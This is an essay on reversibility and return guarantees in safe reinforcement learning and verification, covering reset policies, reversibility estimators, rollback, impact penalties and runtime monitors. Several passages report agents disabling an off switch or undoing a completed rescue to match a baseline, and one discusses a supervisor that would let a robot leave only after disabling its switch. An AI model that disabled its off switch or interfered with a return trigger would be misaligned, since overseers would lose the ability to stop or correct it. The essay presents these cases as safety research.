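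The right requirement depends on why the agent needs a way back. If it only needs to avoid harm, lasting safety is enough, and the agent can still move to states it cannot return from. An agent that has to recharge, deliver what it has found or continue exploring elsewhere needs the stronger requirement.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead limits the expected cost of each training episode. If π_n is the policy in episode n and f* is the true environment, the condition is

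$$J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The agent doesn't need its own way back if someone returns it to the start after each episode. But a limit on expected cost allows rare disasters. If a fall into the pit has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.1, the robot may jump from the ledge once per episode, and it will fall in about one episode out of ten.

In theory, a mentor can replace the assumption that an agent can always return, with little loss in the performance guarantee. Plaut and colleagues note that their regret bound for an agent that can make permanent mistakes but may ask for help grows with the same power of T, the number of time steps, as a bound that Ortner and Ryabko proved in 2012 for agents that can recover from every error.

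## Learning reset policies and estimating reversibility from experience

Many agents can't search a graph for a way back because they don't have one. A robot arm that learns from camera images, for example, has too many states to list and no table of what its actions do. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* points out that judging whether an action is reversible takes a working knowledge of the environment's physics, which such agents usually lack. But they do have a record of what happened when they acted. Researchers have used this record to train a second policy that returns to the start, to find observations that occur in only one order, and to count how often the agent gets back within a few steps.

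### A second policy that returns to the start

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies together. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy learns to bring the system back to a starting state. The reset policy comes with a value function Q_reset(s, a), which estimates how well a reset would go if the agent took action a in state s first. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, then without discounting this value is the probability that the reset succeeds. Training repeats these steps:

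1. The forward policy proposes an action a in the current state s.
2. If Q_reset(s, a) is below a threshold Q_min, the agent does not take the action, and the reset policy takes over immediately. This is an "early abort".
3. Otherwise the agent takes the action, and the forward policy continues until its time runs out. Then the reset policy takes over.
4. If none of the last N reset attempts ended in a starting state, a person resets the system.

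For the robot, accurate values at H would be 1 for "back" and "ramp" and 0.9 for "ledge". A threshold of 0.95 blocks "ledge" in the hall, while the robot still has other options. A threshold of 0.85 allows "ledge" every time. Like Moldovan and Abbeel's replanning, the test doesn't count earlier risks, so the robot could keep crossing the ledge until it fell.

The method approximately checks whether the agent's current reset policy would return it to the start with probability at least Q_min. The best possible reset policy is at least as likely to return, so accurate values for the current policy may underestimate reversibility but can't overestimate it. If the reset policy has not yet learned to use "back", its value in the hall is zero, and the agent may refuse to leave the dock.

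Inaccurate values can also be too high, especially in states the agent has never visited. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. To reduce such errors, they train 20 value functions and, in most experiments, abort if any value is below the threshold. With a single value function, the agent failed to learn a pushing task and still needed many manual resets. But this caution can hinder exploration. In a small grid world, only an agent that aborted when *all* the values were low explored efficiently.

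Step 4 can also misclassify a state as a trap, because reset attempts from states that aren't traps may fail by chance. If each attempt leaves time for only one climb, the robot on the ramp fails three times in a row with probability 0.008, and someone then carries it home unnecessarily. A larger N makes this error rarer but leaves a robot in the pit for longer.

In simulation, an arm trained with the method to push a puck reached the same reward as with ordinary training, using half as many manual resets. A two-legged runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut the arm's manual resets by a further factor of 2.5, though its reward fell by up to a quarter.

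A reset policy can help even when nothing can go permanently wrong. In a task that involves swinging a ball into a cup, an agent without a reset policy kept the ball in the cup after catching it, because this earned the most reward. It never learned to catch a ball that started below the cup. The agent with a reset policy kept dropping the ball, which gave it practice at catching it again.

The method assumes that the agent can reset from at least one state in which the task is complete, so it is unsuitable for a robot that has to leave a parcel somewhere permanently.

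### A budget for human help

*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a general framework for training with few outside resets. The agent starts once and then keeps going. Researchers can score it by how well its current policy would do from a fresh start, or by the average reward it earns while training. The two scores can differ. A robot that closes a door and leaves it shut earns a high average reward, but it gets no further practice at closing doors, so its policy may do poorly from a fresh start.

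Occasional resets enter the model as a small probability ε that the next state comes from the distribution ρ of starting states:

$$\tilde p(s, a, s') = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(s, a, s') + \varepsilon\,\rho(s').$$

Standard benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a person could reasonably intervene every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, which might mean every few hours or days. Like resets between episodes, such interventions let a robot get out of even the pit, but when ε = 0.00001 it waits there for 100,000 steps on average.

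For environments with irreversible states, Sharma and colleagues add a budget h to the state and let the agent ask for help. A request with cost c(s, a) leads from (s, h) to

$$(s',\, h - c(s,a)),$$

and training ends for good if this would leave nothing in the budget. The environment can also force a rescue when it detects that the agent is stuck. Suppose the robot has a budget of 10 and each rescue from the pit costs 3. Staff can rescue it three times, and the fourth fall ends its training. If it jumps from the ledge on every trip, this happens after 40 jumps on average. The budget does not remove irreversibility, because the end of training is itself a trap. It gives each mistake a price that the agent can weigh against what it might learn.

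The agent still has to recognise when it needs help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to estimate whether the current state is irreversible, so that the agent can ask for help when it reaches such a state instead of after a fixed number of failures.

Sharma and colleagues also compared training methods on six simulated tasks, with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows the final scores for the three tasks where the maximum is 1, next to those of an agent with frequent resets.

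| Task | Ordinary learning, rare resets | Learned reset policy, rare resets | Ordinary learning, frequent resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a mug | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Closing a door | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the other three tasks, the learned reset policy did far worse than frequent resets. On the mug task, where it worked, it also made the agent less sensitive to its starting position. When the task began from random positions, that agent lost 14.3% of its performance, while the agent trained with frequent resets lost 37.4%, probably because the first had practised in a wider range of situations.

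### Learned resets in 2026

Newer robots often start from large pre-trained models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models in simulation on 16 tasks of the form "put this object on that one", each lasting 80 steps. When the scene was reset before every task, both models succeeded 65% of the time. With a reset every 2,560 steps, one succeeded 2% of the time and the other never did. Objects spread out until some fell off the table or were out of reach, and the robot then had nothing to learn from.

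Several remedies did not depend on a learned reset. Returning the arm to a fixed pose after each task raised the better model's success rate by about 10 percentage points, to 14%. Also resetting the scene whenever an object had left the table or the robot's reach raised it to 64%. This strategy also did best when every method had the same total of 1,000 resets. But it relies on object positions from the simulator, so a real robot would need to detect them by camera.

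A learned reset in the style of Eysenbach and colleagues did no better than the periodic resets alone. Wu and colleagues explain that moving an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, and that the robot can permanently lose objects while practising it. I find this the most worrying result for learned resets, because the agent most needs a good reset policy before it has learned one.

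Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested the rule of asking for help after N failures on a real, low-cost robot arm. The arm practised putting a cube into a tray and taking it out again, so each task reset the other. They compared asking for help after two failures in a row with asking only when the cube was out of reach. Attempts to place the cube succeeded 62% of the time straight after a failed placement and 60% of the time overall. The arm therefore seemed able to recover from most failures without help, and two in a row were weak evidence that it was stuck.

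The limit of two failures did not save robot time. The test was small (five sessions and 51 minutes of robot time), and the difference in success rates (66% with the limit, 79% without) was not statistically significant. Telrandhe and Sharma propose assigning a penalty to each request for help instead of fixing N in advance. When they replayed their records with such a rule, it never triggered a request for help after a failure, but they have not yet run it on the arm.

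Some recent systems don't use a learned reset policy. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent restores the scene after each success or failure through a series of tool calls, some of which run scripted movements. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models run the whole practice loop.

### Observations that occur in only one order

An agent may often see an intact window before a broken one, but never a broken window before an intact one. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use such patterns to estimate reversibility without any labels from people:

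1. The agent records its runs and picks pairs of observations from the same run.
2. A neural network learns to predict which observation in each pair came first.
3. For an action a in state s, the agent uses the network to estimate how often a resulting state s′ comes before s.

If ψ(s′, s) is the probability that s′ came first in a randomly chosen pair of the two states, the action's score under the current policy π is

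$$\bar\phi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(s,a,\cdot)}\big[\psi_\pi(s', s)\big].$$

A score of 0 means that the agent never sees s again after s′. A score of 0.5 means that both orders are equally common. The agent can receive a penalty for low scores while exploring, or refuse actions whose score is below a threshold.

To see how the score relates to the chance of return, suppose an agent moves back and forth between s and s′, and each time it reaches s′ it gets back to s with probability q. For every move from s to s′ there are on average q moves in the other direction, so the score is

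$$\frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The score is 0.5 for q = 1 and 0.474 for q = 0.9, where q is the chance that the agent returns to s under its current policy. More generally, Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the score is at least q/2, so a score below 0.05 means the agent returns less than one time in ten.

High scores are less informative. If a robot always takes "ledge" in the hall, that action scores 0.474, even though the robot is certain to end up in the pit. A threshold of 0.48 would reject the action, but an error of 0.03 in the network's estimate would then be enough to reject a perfectly reversible action too.

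Grinsztajn and colleagues define an action's degree of reversibility as the best chance of return under *any* policy, but their score depends on what the agent actually does. They can connect the two if the agent tries every action in every state with probability at least ρ. If it could then be sure of undoing an action within K steps, the score is at least

$$\frac{\rho^K}{2}.$$

For ρ = 0.1 and K = 5, this is only 0.000005. An action that takes many steps to undo can therefore look irreversible to an agent that rarely finds the way back by chance.

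### Counting returns within K steps

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal object that the network in this method can overfit to one agent's habits, and that a single threshold suits some states better than others. They replace the network with a running average for each state and action:

1. After taking action a in state s at time t, the agent stores the pair with a deadline of t + K.
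2. If it is in s again by the deadline, the label y is 1. Otherwise y is 0.
3. It then updates its estimate Φ with a small learning rate α:

$$\Phi(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\Phi(s,a) + \alpha\,y.$$

If the agent's behaviour stays the same, Φ settles around the probability that the agent returns within K steps. The agent subtracts a penalty λ(1 − Φ(s, a)) from its reward, so actions it seldom undoes become less attractive.

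This estimate is simpler, but it still depends on how the agent usually acts. Suppose the robot always takes "ledge" in the hall and so never takes "back". Staff return it to the dock after each fall, and a new record begins. The table compares the resulting estimates with the best chance of undoing each action for K = 2, counting the action itself as a step.

| Estimate | "Go" at D | "Ledge" at H |
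|---|---|---|
| Best chance of undoing the action | 1 | 0.9 |
| Success of a fully trained reset policy | 1 | 0.9 |
| Score from the order of observations | 0 | 0.474 |
| K-step estimate Φ | 0 | 0.9 |

Both estimates based on the robot's ordinary behaviour class "go" as irreversible, although one step would undo it, and rate the action that can trap the robot as more reversible. A reset policy avoids this mistake because it earns its reward by reaching the dock, so it learns to take "back" even if the forward policy never does.

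With a learning rate of 0.01 and a starting value of 0.5, Φ for "go" falls to 0.18 after 100 departures and 0.003 after 500. Random exploration helps little. If the robot picks one of its three actions at random on every tenth visit to the hall, it takes "back" one time in 30, and Φ for "go" settles near 0.03. The error can also become permanent. If the robot could wait at the dock, it might learn from the penalty never to leave, and would then collect no evidence that it could have come back.

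### Rollback and its hidden cost

Sorstkins and colleagues combine the estimate with rollback, which puts the agent back in the state it has just left. A low Φ does not trigger this by itself. The agent rolls back if the action turns out much worse than expected:

$$r' + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \;\le\; T \cdot Q(s,a),$$

where r′ is the reward after the penalty, Q is the agent's estimate of future reward, γ is the discount factor and T is a threshold. With T = 3 and negative values, the agent undoes a step that looks at least three times as bad as it expected. The rule needs care where values are positive: if the agent expected 5 points and the result was worth 10, it would undo that step too.

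The experiments tested the method on two small standard problems, with 100,000 episodes for each version. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start. In Taxi, the agent earns 20 points for picking up a passenger and delivering them. It loses 1 point for an ordinary step and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The table shows averages per episode.

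| Version | Cliff: reward | Cliff: falls | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.033 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.069 |

The reversibility estimate slightly reduced performance. The penalty alone did worse than ordinary Q-learning in both problems, and the full method earned less reward than rollback alone. Sorstkins and colleagues therefore recommend using rollback by default and the penalty only sparingly. In Taxi, the best value of K was 0, which leaves the agent almost no time to return.

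Neither problem is a good test of irreversibility, because neither contains a trap. An agent that falls off the cliff can continue from the start, and an illegal pick-up changes only the score.

The large gains from rollback also depend on how the experiment counts rewards. In Taxi, the full method rolled back 111.5 of its 698.7 steps per episode, about as many steps as ordinary Q-learning spent on illegal actions. Losing 1 point on each of the other 587 steps and gaining 20 for a delivery gives the reported average of −567, so the rolled-back steps must have carried no penalty. A 10-point penalty for each would have lowered the average to about −1,682, slightly below that of ordinary Q-learning. The figures for Cliff Walking fit the same pattern. The agent therefore seems to have kept choosing bad actions about as often as it would without rollback, while the simulator cancelled both the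 actions and their penalties.

Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a way to restore the previous state, and that this can be hard to provide in real systems. A program may be able to restore a saved copy, within the limits on undoing an AI agent's actions on files and databases, but the robot in the pit would need staff to rescue it. An agent that could always count on such help would not need to estimate reversibility at all. If help is available only in some states, the agent has to know which ones, and it cannot learn this from Φ, which records only how often the agent came back.

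## What a return guarantee leaves out as a safety requirement

An AI system can satisfy the reset property and still do serious damage, so anyone who uses this property (AG EF home) as a safety requirement has to decide what else to require. Such requirements already fit within guaranteed safe AI, a research programme that aims to prove properties of AI systems instead of relying on tests.

### Return as a specification

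In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. The model may allow a set of probability distributions for each action, which helps when probabilities are unknown, as with human behaviour.

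AG EF home would be a specification. One of the languages that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is probabilistic computation tree logic, which replaces A and E with bounds on probabilities. For a system under a fixed policy, the reset property becomes

$$\text{P}_{\ge 1}\big[\,\text{G}\;\text{P}_{>0}[\,\text{F home}\,]\,\big].$$

In words, the system stays, with probability 1, in states from which it has some chance of getting home.

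This test checks a fixed policy, so a robot fails if it could return but never does. To find out whether the robot could return, the verifier has to consider a separate return policy, as Moldovan and Abbeel do.

The return guarantee also conflicts with the proposal's definition of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover all relevant effects and, where feasible, to include too many rather than too few. Extra transitions are safe for a rule like "never enter the pit", but, as with merged states, they can satisfy AG EF home by adding a way back that doesn't exist. Suppose nobody knows whether staff would lift the robot out of the pit, so the model allows both possibilities. EF home is then true in the pit, and the robot satisfies AG EF home even with "ledge" available.

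The verifier can avoid this by demanding a return policy π_r that works for every set of transition probabilities P that m allows:

$$\max_{\pi_r}\,\min_{P \in m}\,\Pr\nolimits_s^{P,\pi_r}(\text{F home}) \ge \delta \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach.}$$

Extra outcomes in the model now only make the requirement harder to meet, so a pass is reliable again. The robot in the pit fails because, in the model, staff may also leave it there. Extra *actions* can still cause a false pass, for example if the model wrongly lets the robot climb out of the pit.

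The evidence can be short even if finding it is hard. For the robot without "ledge", a simple program only has to check the set {D, H, R} and each state's distance from the dock.

None of the programme's main documents proposes reversibility as a requirement. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out a funding programme based on these ideas for ARIA, a British research agency. The example specification there bounds the probability that somebody comes to harm who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing:

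$$\Pr\big(\exists v:\ v \text{ harmed with the AI} \,\land\, v \text{ unharmed if it does nothing}\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

The second version of the programme, published in May 2026 in Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and verification, but it keeps the comparison with doing nothing. The closest thing to a return guarantee is a footnote by Dalrymple about backup controllers.

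### Harm that somebody repairs

AG EF home places no limit on what happens before the return. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers takes the patient records offline for an hour and then restores every file. Its behavior satisfies the formula, although patients may have received the wrong treatment in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi similarly point out that actions an agent can compensate for can still cause serious harm first.

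The formula therefore needs a companion rule:

$$\text{AG}\,\lnot\text{harm} \;\land\; \text{AG EF home}.$$

If the verifier checks this on a model with all the available actions, the first part also covers the route home, because every state on that route is reachable. If it checks only the states that the AI's usual policy visits, it has to check the return policy for harm separately. For example, a hospital robot might normally avoid a crowded corridor but drive through it when recalled.

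A safety requirement also needs a definition of harm. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an event does harm if it causes an outcome with a utility below some default level and a different event would have led to a better outcome. If the default is 0.8 and the outage lowers the utility of the outcome from 0.9 to 0.5, the outage does harm. But this works only if the description of the outcome includes the outage. If it covers only the state of the files at the end of the day, the utility is 0.9 with or without the outage.

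The return requirement is attractive because nobody has to list everything that could go wrong. The companion rule gives up part of that advantage, since it depends on a list of harms. The return requirement can still catch irreversible harms that are missing from the list.

### Results that are meant to last

An agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Krakovna and colleagues use this example to show that a constraint on keeping the starting state reachable would forbid the omelette however valuable it was. The remedy is to count the finished job as home:

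$$\text{AG EF}\,(\text{start} \lor \text{omelette made}).$$

This version still usefully prevents the agent from starting jobs it cannot finish. Once the agent has broken the eggs for an omelette, it can return home only by finishing the omelette. If the cooker might be out of gas, the agent has to check before breaking them.

The label for a finished job must also include whatever the agent should preserve. In another of their examples, an agent has to get from A to B and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the home set is "agent at B", the agent may break the vase on the way. To prevent this, the designer has to think of the vase in advance and define the home set as "agent at B, vase whole".

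Krakovna and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty for the agent's impact, which they subtract from the task reward. Suppose the penalty for breaking either the vase or the eggs is 10 points. The agent would then take a detour that loses 2 points to avoid the vase, but would still break the eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points. The designer doesn't have to mention vases or eggs, but the agent would also break the vase if the shortcut were worth 50 points. Because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, a penalty can't replace a guarantee where irreversible damage is unacceptable.

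### Changes that the agent did not cause

Krakovna and colleagues also describe a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state is unreachable, so an agent that must keep that state reachable has a reason to take the dish away before the customer can eat it.

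Their answer is to compare the present state with a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Relative reachability measures how many states the agent has made unreachable compared with the baseline. Without discounting, in a deterministic world, it is

$$d = \frac{\text{number of states reachable from the baseline but not from the present state}}{\text{number of states}}.$$

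If we add two vases to the restaurant and ignore everyone's position, there are eight states, because the dish is either there or eaten and each vase is either whole or broken. All eight are reachable from the starting state.

| What happens | Start unreachable | d, compared with the start | d, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer eats, the agent touches nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
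| The agent takes the dish off the belt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The customer eats, the agent breaks one vase | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The customer eats, the agent breaks both | 1 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

Only the penalty in the last column applies to breaking the vases but not to the customer's meal. Under the penalty in the first column, the agent also has no reason to spare the second vase after breaking the first.

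In the sushi experiment, agents that measured relative reachability from the starting state took the dish away, while those that used the do-nothing baseline left it alone and performed nearly as well as possible. Plain unreachability did not cause interference there, but only because the exact starting state became unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty never changed.

Doing nothing also causes problems as a baseline. In another experiment, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase that would have broken at the end of a conveyor belt. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, to make the world match the baseline again. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step removed this incentive. But if the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for one step leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the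 car.

The same flaw affects the specification in the ARIA programme. If the AI controls a moving car and doing nothing means that nobody steers, the passengers come to harm in the baseline, so a controller that crashes the car would meet the specification because it harms nobody who would otherwise have been safe. The baseline has to be a sensible alternative, such as a human driver, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a baseline is hard to define independently of the task.

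### A way home that nobody takes

An agent that can return won't necessarily do so. Control engineers usually address this by giving the job to a separate component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches for imminent danger and switches control to a backup controller. In Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, the backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

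Engineers traditionally had to prove in advance that the backup was safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. Dalrymple's footnote adopts their design:

1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The verifier tries to certify that, after this action, the backup could still very likely bring the system to a safe region.
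3. If it succeeds in time, the system takes the action. If not, the backup takes over, with the certificate from the previous step.

A system that starts with a working backup therefore keeps one, as long as the certificates are correct. As with a learned reset policy's early aborts, a strict enough threshold blocks "ledge" in the hall. A certified backup is more useful than knowing that some path leads home, because the verifier has checked the controller that the system will use to return.

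Safety also requires someone or something to notice that a return is necessary. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a computer-operating agent that checks reversible actions as well as irreversible ones, because there may be nothing later to undo a mistake. For example, if the last step of a plan fails, no later step would reveal the failure.

A robot that staff switch off in the hall cannot get home, so "off" is a trap unless the designer counts it as home or includes a restart in the model. Suppose the model counts "off" as home only at the dock, and the robot can disable its switch. A supervisor computed from this model would let the robot leave the dock only after it had disabled the switch.

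Krakovna and colleagues found a related problem in an experiment with an off switch. Agents with the do-nothing baseline disabled the switch if they were penalized only for losing options, because staying on loses no options. Agents penalized for any change in their options left it alone, but such a penalty can also discourage improvements. Agents that used the starting state as the baseline also left the switch alone, so the do-nothing baseline can put the off switch at risk even though it protects the customer's sushi.

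### Information that gets out

Suppose an agent publishes a customer list by mistake and restores the old web page five minutes later. A model that records only the page has the reset property, but anyone who copied the list still has it.

The designer can add a label "leaked" that stays true once it becomes true, and exclude leaked states from the home set. AG EF home then implies AG ¬leaked, because no path leads home from a leaked state. For information, then, a return requirement only prohibits disclosing it. Waghmare and Sufi similarly classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the message.

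A leaked password is a milder case because its owner can change it. Anyone who saw the old password still knows it but can no longer use it to log in. Changing the password doesn't undo anything an intruder did in the meantime.

Dalrymple's programme document uses the word "irreversibly" only when discussing disclosure. It warns that the programme's own machine-learning results could help people misuse AI and so must not spread irreversibly at first.

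### Traps that the model omits

If the robot's model has no pit, the verifier will correctly prove that the robot can always get home in the model, but the real robot can still fall in. Optimisation makes a fall more likely. If jumping from the ledge earns a reward, a search for the best policy that passes the check will choose the jump because the model omits the danger.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

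$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.90 after 100 steps and 0.37 after 1,000. The reset property covers an unlimited number of steps, so the bound tends to zero. A useful guarantee needs a time limit that includes the return to the home state. With 100 steps out and 20 back, the bound is 0.89. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying systems for limited periods, and shutting a system down or putting it in a safe mode if it fails verification for the next period.

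Another recommendation is to watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a backup controller when they appear. This helps if the signs appear before the robot enters a trap. A robot whose model omits a pit may detect nothing unexpected until it falls in, and its backup controller may rely on the same model.

Their more general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. I think that is right, but someone still has to check those assumptions. Ammann accepts that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

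### Questions for a reviewer

The labels that software tools carry will not settle whether an action is reversible. In the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, a provider can mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi point out that these marks do not directly specify how to undo an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. They also reject "there is an undo command" as a sufficient reason to let an agent act alone. A reviewer should ask:

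- Which states count as home, and would it be acceptable for the system to stay in each of them?
- What does the description of the state leave out? Other people's knowledge and their later work are easy to miss.
- Does the return depend on luck, or on somebody's help? If so, how likely is it to succeed, and how long could it take?
- Who or what carries out the return, and does it already have the necessary permissions?
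- What would trigger the return, and can the agent interfere with the trigger?
- Has anyone tested the return from the situation where it would be needed? An undo that works for an ordinary Git commit can fail for a merge.
- When does the option expire? If a company deletes its backups after 30 days, a deletion that was reversible on day 29 is permanent on day 31.
- What harm could occur before the return or on the way back?
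- If the original state is out of reach anyway, what is the baseline, and is it a sensible alternative?
- What evidence is there that the model contains the real traps? A record of successful returns is not enough.
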